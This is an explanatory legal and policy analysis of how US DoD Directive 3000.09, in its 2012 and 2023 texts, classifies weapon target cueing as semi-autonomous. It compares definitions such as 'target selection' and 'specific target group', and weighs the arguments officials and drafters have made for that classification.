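# Target cueing as a semi-autonomous function under US DoD Directive 3000.09

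## What the directive covers and how a weapon proposes a target

Target cueing is the step in which a weapon's software draws a person's attention to a possible target it has detected. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", sets US policy on the practice. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. If a machine finds vehicles, tracks them and marks them on a screen, but a person keeps control over which ones are attacked, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous. It then does not need the top-level approval required for autonomous weapons that aren't exempt. The person may only have to tap a touchscreen, and critics doubt that this amounts to selecting a target.

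### Status and scope

A DoD directive is internal policy, not a statute. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the rulebook for these documents, limits directives to setting policy, assigning responsibilities and delegating authority inside the department. ("Department of War" has been the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025.) Rules for the public or other agencies go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) therefore binds the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defense agencies. It does not bind a drone manufacturer or an ally flying the same drone, though in practice the manufacturer wants a product the Pentagon is free to buy.

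The department wrote the directive and can change it without a vote in Congress, but Congress has imposed reporting requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three: the Secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the text, report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver under the directive.

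The directive may change soon. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it, an order that Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses, but no reissued version appears to have come out by early December. The 2026 rulebook limits directives of this kind to 12 pages and bars them from including procedures. The 2023 text runs to 24 pages and sets out a review process in some detail, so the department will have to cut part of it or move that part to another document, unless it grants a waiver.

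Senior officers have misread the directive as a ban. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes an Army colonel in charge of counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that policy gave him no authority to take the human out of the loop. Allen wrote that the colonel was "simply wrong". DoD policy does not require a "human in the loop" and never uses the phrase. The directive permits autonomous weapons and requires extra review for some of them.

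The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapon systems, from design to use in the field, and expressly includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually (such as laser- or wire-guided munitions), mines and unexploded ordnance. The 2023 version added an exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems. Read literally, the directive can therefore apply to detector software on an armed drone but not to the same software on an unarmed surveillance drone.

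### Why the Pentagon wrote it in 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) aimed to set policy and assign responsibilities for autonomous functions in weapons, and to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* adds the concern that an accident with such a weapon could start or widen a conflict. The directive lists software errors, jamming and decoys as possible causes of failure, along with human error and failures in the interaction between person and machine. It therefore covers an operator who accepts a bad cue as well as a seeker that homes on the wrong ship.

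In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, urged the department to use autonomy more aggressively, as the Federation of American Scientists recalled in its notice of the directive's release. By the time of that release, Human Rights Watch had published "Losing Humanity" and was calling for a broad ban. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which also wanted a ban, observed that the Pentagon released the directive quietly as news of the report was spreading. The directive is unlikely to have been a reply to the report, because internal coordination takes a long time. The 2026 rulebook allows 160 working days for a new issuance after drafting, and if the process in 2012 was nearly as slow, the report can at most have affected the release date.

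Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, described it in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) as a process for thinking through and reviewing weapons, and said it did not settle the overarching policy question. *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), a news item in the journal *Industrial Robot*, reported that officials at the time thought the technology could be years away. That fits a document mostly about who must approve what. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013 to keep humans in charge of lethal decisions, cited the directive favorably as the first public policy of its kind from any country.

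### From detection to impact

Militaries call the sequence that ends in a strike the kill chain and divide it in different ways. Seven steps are enough to explain cueing. First, a sensor detects something that stands out from the background. Software or a person then tracks it, joining successive detections into the path of one moving object. Identification gives the object a class, such as truck or tank, and ideally a side. The machine then proposes the object to an operator as a target, and this proposal is the cue. Next comes selection, which the directive's 2012 text defines as the determination that a target is to be engaged and its 2023 text defines as the identification of a target for engagement. Engagement is the use of force, which for a drone that carries its own warhead means committing to the final dive. Finally, the weapon guides itself to impact, or someone guides it.

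Machines have long handled the end of this chain. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, cite Vietnam War bombs that steered themselves onto bridges once people had identified them. Image recognition has changed the middle of the chain, because a camera and a small computer can now label objects in video while the drone is flying. The software is usually modest. Horowitz and Kahn point out that a program running on a weapon must be narrow and well bounded, and that large language models have no clear use there yet.

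An image detector takes in a picture and returns a list of boxes around objects, each with a name. Most current detectors are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network on pictures in which people have already drawn boxes around the objects of interest and named them. The network produces its own boxes and names, and an algorithm measures how far these are from the human ones and adjusts the numbers to shrink the gap, repeating the process many thousands of times. The network's performance depends heavily on the training pictures, and CSIS warns that it can drop if the battlefield changes and nobody retrains the model.

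In flight, each video frame reaches the network as a grid of pixel values. For each candidate object the network outputs four numbers that fix a rectangle (two for position, two for width and height) and a score between 0 and 1 for each class it has learned. Suppose one rectangle gets 0.91 for "tank" and 0.06 for "truck". The software labels it "tank" with a confidence of 0.91. Many designs then clean up in two ways:

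- The software discards every box whose best score falls below a threshold, say 0.5. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed vehicles.
- A network often puts several boxes around one vehicle, so the software compares overlapping boxes, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. Where that ratio is high, it keeps the box with the better score and drops the other.

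The score measures only how strongly a patch of the image matches what the network learned to label as a tank. A score of 0.91 means a 91 percent chance of a tank only if testers have found, in similar conditions, that about 91 percent of patches with that score are tanks. A good decoy can score as high as a real tank. A detector trained only on vehicle types gives no information about whether the crew is trying to surrender or whether civilians are sheltering behind the vehicle.

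Cueing is the first step that shows anything to a person. It puts the surviving boxes on the operator's display, often with labels, scores and a ranking. The ranking can follow the scores or some other rule, such as distance or the priority that planners give to a type of vehicle. Cueing mostly saves the operator search time. Instead of searching the whole scene for vehicles, perhaps on several feeds at once, the operator starts from a short list and can spend the time checking it. An object that scored below the threshold gets no box but is still visible in the video.

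### Three categories and an operator

The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the technology is. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The Israeli Harpy drone, which is decades old and needs only traditional software, fits this definition. In its autonomous mode, according to CSIS, it loiters over an area for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, and attacks the source.

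An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a kind of autonomous weapon. It selects and engages targets in the same way, and the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, but its design gives operators the "ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. Under the definition, the weapon may automate certain functions, including cueing, provided that the operator retains control over the decision to select targets. Writers outside the Pentagon often describe autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop, on the loop and in the loop, respectively.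 All three must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that the directive does not define.

The directive defines an operator as a "person who operates a platform or weapon system." The 2012 version used "human operator" in its definitions of the categories, and the 2023 version dropped "human." Scharre (2023) pointed out in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the new version, that the glossary still defines the operator as a person, so one program cannot serve as the operator of another. The definition sets no minimum for what that person must see, know or do, but other paragraphs require the services to certify that operators have had training and to design interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

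### A drone and three vehicles

For example, a small armed drone with a detector of this kind flies over a road, and three vehicles come into the camera's view. The detector draws a box around each, labels them as armored vehicles and ranks them by score, at 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62. An operator some kilometers away looks at the screen and taps one, and the drone turns toward it. Then jamming cuts the radio link, and nobody can call the drone back. It keeps the tapped vehicle in view, corrects its course as the vehicle moves, and flies itself to impact.

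Weapons much like this exist. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal.

The directive classes the drone in the three-vehicle example as semi-autonomous despite the lost link, because the operator had tapped the vehicle before the link failed. Under the 2012 text, if communications fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and engage a target that an authorized operator has not already selected. The 2023 text does not state this rule, but a drone designed to switch from the tapped vehicle to one of the other two would still not meet its definition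 of semi-autonomous, because the operator chose one vehicle and not the group. Critics who object to the tap dispute the semi-autonomous label even for a drone that continues toward the tapped vehicle.

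## How the 2012 and 2023 texts classify cueing

The directive classifies cueing as semi-autonomous in one glossary entry. The entry gives a general rule about which targets a weapon may attack, then describes two kinds of weapon that satisfy it: those that use software to find targets and propose them to an operator, and homing missiles that lock on after launch. In 2023 the Department of Defense changed only a few words of the 2012 entry, but it also rewrote the separate definition of "target selection", on which the entry depends.

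### The general rule

Under the general rule, a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" what an operator has selected. The rule restricts only engagement, so the weapon may freely search for, detect and track targets. It also does not specify when the operator must select a target. For example, a pilot can choose one before firing a missile, and a drone operator can choose one an hour after launch.

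The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do, so a malfunction doesn't make it autonomous. If a drone loses the tank that an operator tapped and hits a truck beside it, that malfunction has caused an unintended engagement. The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "can" do. A drone therefore seems to meet both definitions if its software is good enough to attack alone but the Army means to use it only with an operator's approval.

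The Department of Defense mostly resolved this overlap by classifying weapons according to their intended function. The 2023 text requires top officials to approve autonomous weapons that are not exempt before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The intended function also limits use in the field, because both texts require combatant commanders to get specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt categories.

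### Ranking vehicles before anyone has chosen one

The entry lists cueing among the jobs that the weapon may do by itself. The weapon may acquire, track and identify "potential targets", cue them to operators, prioritize "selected targets", time its fire, and home in on selected targets. Targets are "potential" up to and including the cue, and "selected" from prioritization onward. The operator chooses targets between cueing and prioritization, and the list omits this step because it isn't one of the weapon's jobs.

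The list includes prioritizing selected targets, which means ordering targets that an operator has already chosen, such as by deciding which of three approved vehicles to hit first. A detector that ranks three vehicles by score before the operator has chosen any is ranking potential targets, a function the list doesn't include.

The directive probably still allows a system to rank potential targets, because the list is introduced by "including, but not limited to", which makes its items examples. Ranking is also close to cueing, since any display has to put potential targets in some order. However, the drafters wrote "potential" and "selected" in neighboring items and presumably saw the difference. If they had meant to allow ranking at any stage, they could have written "prioritizing targets". Lawyers often draw this kind of inference from statutes, but it is weak when the drafters have stated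 that the list is incomplete.

If ranking is allowed, the main limit on it is the proviso at the end of the list, which permits these functions "provided that operator control is retained over the decision to select" targets. An operator shown a ranked list of three vehicles keeps that decision and can choose the lowest-ranked one. If the software detects forty vehicles but displays only the top three, the operator still chooses, but from a set that the software has narrowed by a rule the operator may not know. Neither text addresses this case. Read literally, the proviso requires operator control only over the decision to select a target. Nobody selected the thirty-seven vehicles that were not displayed, so the weapon would still qualify as semi-autonomous.

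### What the proviso requires

Under the directive's glossary, a drone that attacks after ten seconds unless the operator presses "cancel" is not semi-autonomous, because selecting a target takes a positive act and letting the time run out is not one. The wording of the proviso alone might allow such a drone, since an operator with a veto has some control over the decision without making it. But the general rule requires that an operator selected the target, and the directive classes a weapon that goes ahead without further operator input as autonomous even if the operator can override it.

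The proviso sets no minimum time for the operator to look at the screen, and it doesn't require the operator to have any information apart from the machine's own video, box and label. Neither text defines "control".

The 2023 revision deleted several references to "control", including one in a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty banning weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, objected to the deletions. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, a Pentagon official replied that the term had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from "judgment", so it was cleaner to remove it. Yet the department kept the word in the proviso that determines whether a cueing weapon is semi-autonomous, changing only "human control" to "operator control".

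### Missiles that lock on after launch

The directive classes some missiles as semi-autonomous even though they find their target only after launch and nobody confirms what they have found. They fall under a separate clause on "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions. For example, a crew detects an enemy ship, decides to attack it, and fires a missile toward its expected position. Near that position, the missile switches on its seeker, a sensor such as a small radar in the nose, which locks onto a ship within the area it can search. The directive calls this area the "acquisition basket". The clause covers munitions that rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only targets an operator selected.

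A ship moving at 20 knots can travel about three kilometers in five minutes, so after a five-minute flight the missile may have to search a circle of that radius around the ship's last known position. That circle probably contains one ship in the open ocean, but in a busy strait it may also contain a ferry. The crew can reduce the risk by firing from closer range or by sending the missile updates on the ship's position during the flight, but the directive sets no minimum probability that the missile will find the right ship.

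A missile crew selects a ship before the missile detects it, whereas a cueing drone detects vehicles before the operator selects one. The clause on homing missiles can't cover a drone that finds previously unknown vehicles and attacks the one with the highest score, because no operator would have selected that vehicle before or after launch. A drone sent to search a road for unknown vehicles is semi-autonomous only if someone chooses among them during the flight.

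### The two texts side by side

The 2012 wording was in force for a little over ten years. The Department of Defense amended the directive once in that time, in May 2017, and described the changes as administrative. The amendment updated titles and references and removed a clause under which the directive could have expired in November 2022. It did not change the definitions, so every change that matters for cueing dates from January 2023.

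| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target or specific group of targets is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target or specific group of targets for engagement |
| Who selects | A "human operator"; the glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a weapon system | An "operator"; the glossary defines this as a person who operates a platform or weapon system |
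| Proviso | "Human control" over the decision to select | "Operator control" over the decision to select |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks; a general class or specific type of target does not count |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and engage new targets | No specific rule |
| Weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes | No express rule | Count as autonomous for senior review, though some uses are exempt |

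*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a critical article on the revision, singles out the replacement of "human operator" with "operator". The word "human" was redundant, because the 2012 glossary already defined an operator as a person. The addition of "platform" may matter slightly, because someone who flies an aircraft without running its weapons now counts as an operator.

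### From "determination" to "identification"

The change to the definition of "target selection" is harder to dismiss. If the 2012 definition is substituted for the term, the proviso requires the operator to keep control over the decision that a particular target is to be engaged. With the 2023 definition, the operator must keep control over the decision to identify a particular target for engagement. But the same sentence includes identifying potential targets among the machine's jobs, so the distinction between the operator's role and the machine's depends on the words "potential" and "for engagement".

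The two texts may classify the same cueing system differently. For example, a drone's software might put a box around a single vehicle, prompt the operator to approve an attack, and wait until the operator presses "yes". Under the 2012 text, the operator has clearly selected the target, because pressing "yes" determines that the vehicle is to be engaged. Under the 2023 text, the software arguably selected it, because picking the vehicle out of the scene and putting it forward for attack can fairly be described as identifying a target for engagement. If so, no operator selected the target and the weapon isn't semi-autonomous. It isn't autonomous either, because an autonomous weapon can both select and engage targets without further intervention, and this one waits for approval. The weapon would then belong to neither category, which is unlikely to be what the department wanted.

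The new wording could also reduce what the operator has to do. Determining that a vehicle is to be engaged means deciding to use force, whereas identifying it for engagement might only mean nominating it for a commander to approve or agreeing that the box is around the right object. A military service that wanted to ask little of its operators would find the 2023 definition easier to satisfy.

A more natural reading keeps the line where it was in 2012. Identifying a potential target means working out what an object is, and identifying a target for engagement means designating it as the thing to attack. A detector that labels a box "tank" has identified the object, correctly or not, but hasn't designated it for attack, since the drone won't attack until the operator answers. The grammar of the definition supports this reading, because if the machine's identification already counted as selection,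 the same sentence would both allow a function and rule it out. The proviso also still refers to a "decision", which suggests that the operator must do more than agree with a label.

Scharre, who led the original drafting, wrote in his annotated copy that the substance of the semi-autonomous definition had not changed. His comment is good evidence about that definition but weaker evidence about "target selection", because his copy of the glossary omits that entry.

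Officials have explained the revision mostly in general terms. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that one aim was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way. He called the result "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The announcement carried by ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, and described the core of the directive as unchanged. The official at the civil society briefing did explain some individual edits. "Shall" became "will" because of the department's style guide, and the new definition of "unintended engagement" was meant to be broader than the old one. Human Rights Watch records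 no explanation for "target selection", and no other explanation from an official or a drafter has been found.

The drafters may have changed "determination" to "identification" in the definition of target selection because "identification" better describes what a missile's seeker does. Outside its glossary, the 2023 directive uses "target selection" twice, both times for something a machine does. It applies to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", and it requires officials reviewing an autonomous weapon to consider its "target selection and engagement logic". The 2012 directive did not use the phrase outside its glossary. This explanation is a guess, and the older definition also had to work for machines, since the 2012 text already described autonomous weapons as able to "select" targets.

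If the aim was a common understanding, this edit worked against it, because readers must now infer from context what the 2012 definition stated outright. The department could restore the older word in the update ordered in June 2026, or in the annual reviews that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes, are to follow it.

### How specific a target group has to be

Scharre considered the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. The term had caused much confusion, and it affects how much a semi-autonomous weapon may do on its own. Without a definition, a contractor could argue that all enemy tanks of one model formed a specific target group. By that argument, a weapon sent to hunt that model would have been semi-autonomous, because an operator had selected the "group" before launch. The 2023 definition rules out this argument because a model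 of tank doesn't count as a group.

It is still unclear how strict the definition is. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. An operator did select the formation, including every tank in it, but Just Security suggests that the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice.

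The way detectors work supports that view. A detector that finds a tank behind a barn can establish, at best, that it is a tank. The software can't distinguish it from another unit's tank that was never in the formation, unless a sensor has tracked it continuously since the operator's decision or it has an identifying mark. Without either, the swarm is in effect searching for any tank within a boundary. The boundary limits how many tanks the drones can find, but it doesn't turn a class of target into a group that somebody selected. On a strict reading, the drones would have to cue the scattered tanks individually or as new groups, and an operator would have to select again. The definition doesn't require that reading, and a commander with a failing radio link would have a strong reason to prefer a looser one.

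An operator can accept a whole group of targets with one tap on the screen. The definition doesn't limit the number of targets in a group or require the operator to look at each one.

### When the link fails

The 2023 text deleted the 2012 rule on lost communications, which was a design requirement for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. This changes little in most cases, because a drone designed to pick a new target when the link fails doesn't meet the semi-autonomous definition anyway.

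The new provision on weapons with two modes also covers some of the cases the old rule covered. A drone that asks for approval while it has a link, and finds and attacks targets on its own when it has none, has an autonomous mode. It therefore needs senior review unless it falls under another exemption, such as the one for certain operator-supervised defenses of ships and bases. Scharre gives the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air and missile defense system as examples of weapons whose modes differ in autonomy. A cueing drone may use the same detector, tracker and guidance in both modes, and the difference may be a line of code that makes it wait for the operator's approval.

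The deletion matters more for unplanned behavior. Suppose an unnoticed flaw in a software update makes a jammed drone switch to the nearest similar vehicle when it loses sight of its target. That design would have violated the 2012 rule regardless of what the engineers intended. Under the 2023 text, the drone is still "intended" to attack only the tapped vehicle, so it is still classified as semi-autonomous, and the department has to catch the flaw through the testing that the directive requires for all these weapons.

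The 2023 text is stricter about when a weapon must end an engagement. The 2012 version required weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe consistent with what commanders and operators intended, or else to terminate the engagement or "seek" more input from an operator. The 2023 version adds geographic area and other constraints to the timeframe, and it replaces "seek" with "obtain". A jammed drone could meet the 2012 requirement by continuing to seek input, but under the 2023 wording it must terminate the engagement if it can't finish the attack within the intended time and area, because it can't obtain input.

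### The drone under both texts

In the example of the armed drone and the three vehicles, the drone acquired, tracked, identified and cued potential targets, then homed in on the selected one. These functions are all on the list of permitted functions. Ranking the targets by score is not, so it is permitted only if the list is open-ended. By tapping the vehicle, the operator both determined that it was to be engaged and identified it for engagement, so the drone is semi-autonomous under either text. Small changes to the example would change the classification.

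| Variation | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| The software proposes one vehicle and the operator presses "yes" | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous on the more natural reading of "identification" |
| The drone attacks the top-ranked vehicle after ten seconds unless the operator cancels | Autonomous, with human supervision | Autonomous, with operator supervision |
| Before launch, the operator orders an attack on any armored vehicle the drone finds on the road | Probably autonomous, but "specific target group" has no definition | Autonomous, because a class of target is not a specific group |
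| The link fails before any tap, and the drone is designed to choose a vehicle itself | Breaks the rule on lost communications, so it needs senior review | Has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless exempt |

The two texts agree in most of these cases. The 2023 text is clearer about an order to attack a whole class of vehicle, while the 2012 text is clearer when a machine proposes one target and a person accepts it, which is the case closest to the critics' complaint. The person's acceptance is easy to describe as a determination but harder to describe as an identification, because the machine has already identified the target.

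Neither definition depends on how the operator reached the decision. An operator who taps the 0.91 box after half a second because it is at the top has selected a target, and so has one who studies the video for a minute and notices that the "armored vehicle" is towing a farm trailer. The separate requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to both operators, but it governs how the services design weapons and train people and is not part of the definition of semi-autonomous.

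## The case for classing cueing as semi-autonomous

Officials and drafters have defended the directive's approach since 2012, but usually while arguing about autonomous weapons in general, and they have said little about cueing. The main defenders are Paul Scharre; Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update; Gregory Allen of CSIS; and the US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They make five arguments that apply to cueing. Several of these show that cueing is lawful or useful, but not that the operator selects the target.

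### Responsibility for the attack

The law of war requires attackers to aim only at military objectives and to avoid attacks they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a November 2017 US paper for the Geneva talks which shares the directive's title, argued that these duties fall on people and states, not on weapons. The person who fires a missile must therefore work out whether its target is a military objective. By the same reasoning, when a detector draws a box around a truck, the legal judgment is still left to the operator who taps the box. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) added that machines are "not intervening moral agents", so people remain responsible for a decision to attack, regardless of what the software contributed to it.

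The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) contains the closest official treatment of cueing. It describes three ways to use a weapon's autonomous functions: to hit a target the operator has already chosen, to inform the operator's choice of target, or to select and engage targets the operator didn't know about when activating the weapon. Cueing is the second of these. The paper's example is counter-battery radar, which works out where incoming shells came from so that artillery can fire back there. The commander may use the radar's information, weighing it with whatever else is available.

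Whether a commander may rely on such an assessment depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the operator gives the assessment relative to other evidence, and how urgent the decision is. It seems reasonable to strike if the machine rarely makes that mistake, intelligence reports support the assessment and the unit is in combat. The operator should look for more information first if the machine is often wrong, the context contradicts the assessment and there is no hurry. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposed the same test to other governments.

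A low false positive rate can mislead an operator who ignores how much civilian traffic there is. Suppose a detector mislabels 2 percent of civilian trucks as armored vehicles and finds 80 percent of armored vehicles. On a road with 200 civilian trucks and five armored vehicles, it will produce on average four false cues and four correct ones. An operator who accepts every cue because the detector labels 98 percent of trucks correctly will attack as many trucks as armored vehicles.

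A more basic problem with the argument from responsibility is that it applies equally to autonomous weapons. According to the US papers, a commander who activates a weapon that picks its own targets is responsible for using it. If so, responsibility can't be what makes a cueing weapon semi-autonomous. The argument needs a further claim about what the person decided, and Scharre and Horowitz (2015) supply one in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They say that someone who uses a semi-autonomous weapon decides on particular targets, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon decides to destroy a general class of targets over a wide area. They propose defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that "a human has decided are to be engaged". They avoid the word "decision" for anything the machine does, because it would raise questions about machine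 intelligence and free will.

The argument therefore fits the 2012 definition of target selection, with its "determination", better than the 2023 one.

Even with the further claim, the argument doesn't establish that the operator judged anything. The law holds people to contracts they signed without reading, but nobody takes the signature as proof that they read them. The operator's responsibility may also mean little in practice. According to the 2017 paper, the law judges people on the information they had at the time, and accidents and malfunctions are not violations in themselves, even if they kill civilians. An operator who had only the machine's box and label, and accepted them in good faith, would have a fairly good defense if the vehicle turned out to be a bus. The 2019 test narrows that defense if the operator had time to look further.

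### Radar, torpedoes and missiles

Militaries have for decades used machines to point out targets, and defenders of the semi-autonomous classification argue that a stricter definition would class ordinary weapons as autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. A computer identifies potential targets, typically from radar data, and passes them to the pilot, who can't see the other aircraft, even in an image. The pilot weighs this information with the aircraft's altitude and speed, the signals that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves, and the overall situation, then decides whether to fire. If the computer's identification counted as selecting the target, this routine shot would no longer be semi-autonomous.

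Scharre and Horowitz make a similar point about homing weapons. The German Second World War Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 meters, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found, because firing it into empty ocean would have wasted it. Critics such as Gubrud have suggested that a weapon with a seeker selects its own target. Scharre and Horowitz answered that autonomous weapons would then be nearly three-quarters of a century old and the debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". In their view, a definition that includes large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because people are worried about something new.

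The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) says that the Pentagon developed its definitions after considering existing weapons. Meier's opening statement for the United States at the 2016 talks, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), is weaker support. Meier said that homing munitions and existing defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis were not "lethal autonomous weapons". But he was separating old weapons from the "emerging technologies" on the agenda, and two years later the United States listed Patriot and Aegis among "defensive autonomous weapon systems". His statement therefore doesn't show which weapons the directive classes as autonomous.

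Homing weapons are a poor precedent for cueing, as Scharre and Horowitz's own comparison of two radar-attacking weapons shows. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometers and travels at over 1,200 kilometers an hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. Its crew must know of a particular radar before launch or the missile will probably be wasted. The Israeli Harpy has a range of 500 kilometers and travels at 185 kilometers an hour, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours, and its crew doesn't need to know of a particular radar before launch. A drone that cues vehicles to an operator can also loiter and search, so its flight time, unlike the HARM's, doesn't force anyone to choose a target in advance.

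The fighter pilot is a much better precedent, because the pilot also accepts or rejects what a computer has identified. But the pilot has evidence apart from the computer's identification, whereas the operator of a small drone may have only the video and the box. Long use also doesn't prove that a practice is safe. The US paper of August 2018 mentions Patriot batteries accidentally shooting down friendly aircraft and, drawing on studies of these incidents, says that operator error often causes such failures and that better training could prevent some of them.

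The precedent argument works against a rule that counts any identification by a machine as selection, because that rule would reclassify much of what air forces and navies already do. The argument is weak against a narrower rule, such as one requiring operators to have some evidence besides the cue before they approve an attack, because the pilot in the example would already meet that requirement.

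### More information and better aim

People miss a great deal when they observe a battlefield unaided, and defenders of the semi-autonomous classification argue that cueing leaves operators better informed. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) describes a Pentagon effort to have software find objects of interest in surveillance video. Analysts can then search more footage and spend more time on work that needs human judgment. Commanders might learn of civilians, hospitals or cultural sites they would otherwise have overlooked. The paper also describes Boomerang, which uses microphones and computers to locate the source of gunfire in less than a second, so that troops under fire are less likely to shoot back at the wrong place.

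The defenders also point to improved accuracy. During the Vietnam War, US aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge for seven years with hundreds of sorties and bombs before destroying it with a handful of laser-guided bombs. Accurate weapons can also carry smaller warheads. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that guidance and automated target identification have given people more control over force, because militaries that once bombed whole cities can now attack one building, or one floor of it.

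The evidence about aim has little bearing on cueing, because the pilots who attacked the bridge knew where it was and needed help hitting it. If a cue points to the wrong truck, an accurate weapon that follows it will hit that truck.

The claim about information is more relevant, but it depends on what the developers trained the detector to find. A detector trained to mark both armored vehicles and people on foot could warn an operator about a family beside the road. One trained only on armored vehicles speeds up the search for them and may draw the operator's attention away from the family. The April 2018 paper mostly describes what such software could do and doesn't measure whether cueing has reduced civilian deaths.

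Cueing's usefulness also doesn't determine whether it is semi-autonomous. According to the same paper, weapons can be more accurate if they identify, select and engage targets automatically, but that accuracy doesn't make them semi-autonomous. The benefits are a reason to permit cueing and perhaps not to require extra approvals for it. One version of the argument does concern target selection. In August 2018 the United States argued that automating basic tasks can give an operator more time to understand the broader situation, and so to exercise better judgment. That is plausible, but a military service could instead use the saved time to give each operator more drones, and only evidence about operators can show which happens.

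### Duties that apply to every weapon

The semi-autonomous label exempts a weapon from senior review but not from the rest of the directive. Horowitz stressed to reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense, that the directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for appropriate human judgment. The Department of Defense sets several other requirements for both kinds of weapon. Adding an approval button therefore does not free a weapon from scrutiny, though each requirement leaves some question about the approval itself unresolved.

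| Duty | What the 2023 text requires | What it leaves open for a confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | A design that lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force | What level is appropriate |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and further tests after software changes | Whether testers must measure how often operators catch false cues |
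| Training | Certification that operators have had training in the system's capabilities and the rules that govern its use | How well an operator must do at spotting false cues |
| Interface | A display that trained operators can readily understand and that shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's | What evidence the display must show besides the cue |
| Legal review | A review of the weapon's consistency with domestic and international law before the department acquires or modifies it | Whether a particular approval was lawful |

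The 2023 text made some of these duties more detailed. Relevant personnel must now be able to understand and audit the weapon's technologies and data sources. Acquisition rules must require programs to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding, so a program office can't just assume that its cueing drone is semi-autonomous. But Scharre noticed that the department also softened one requirement. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

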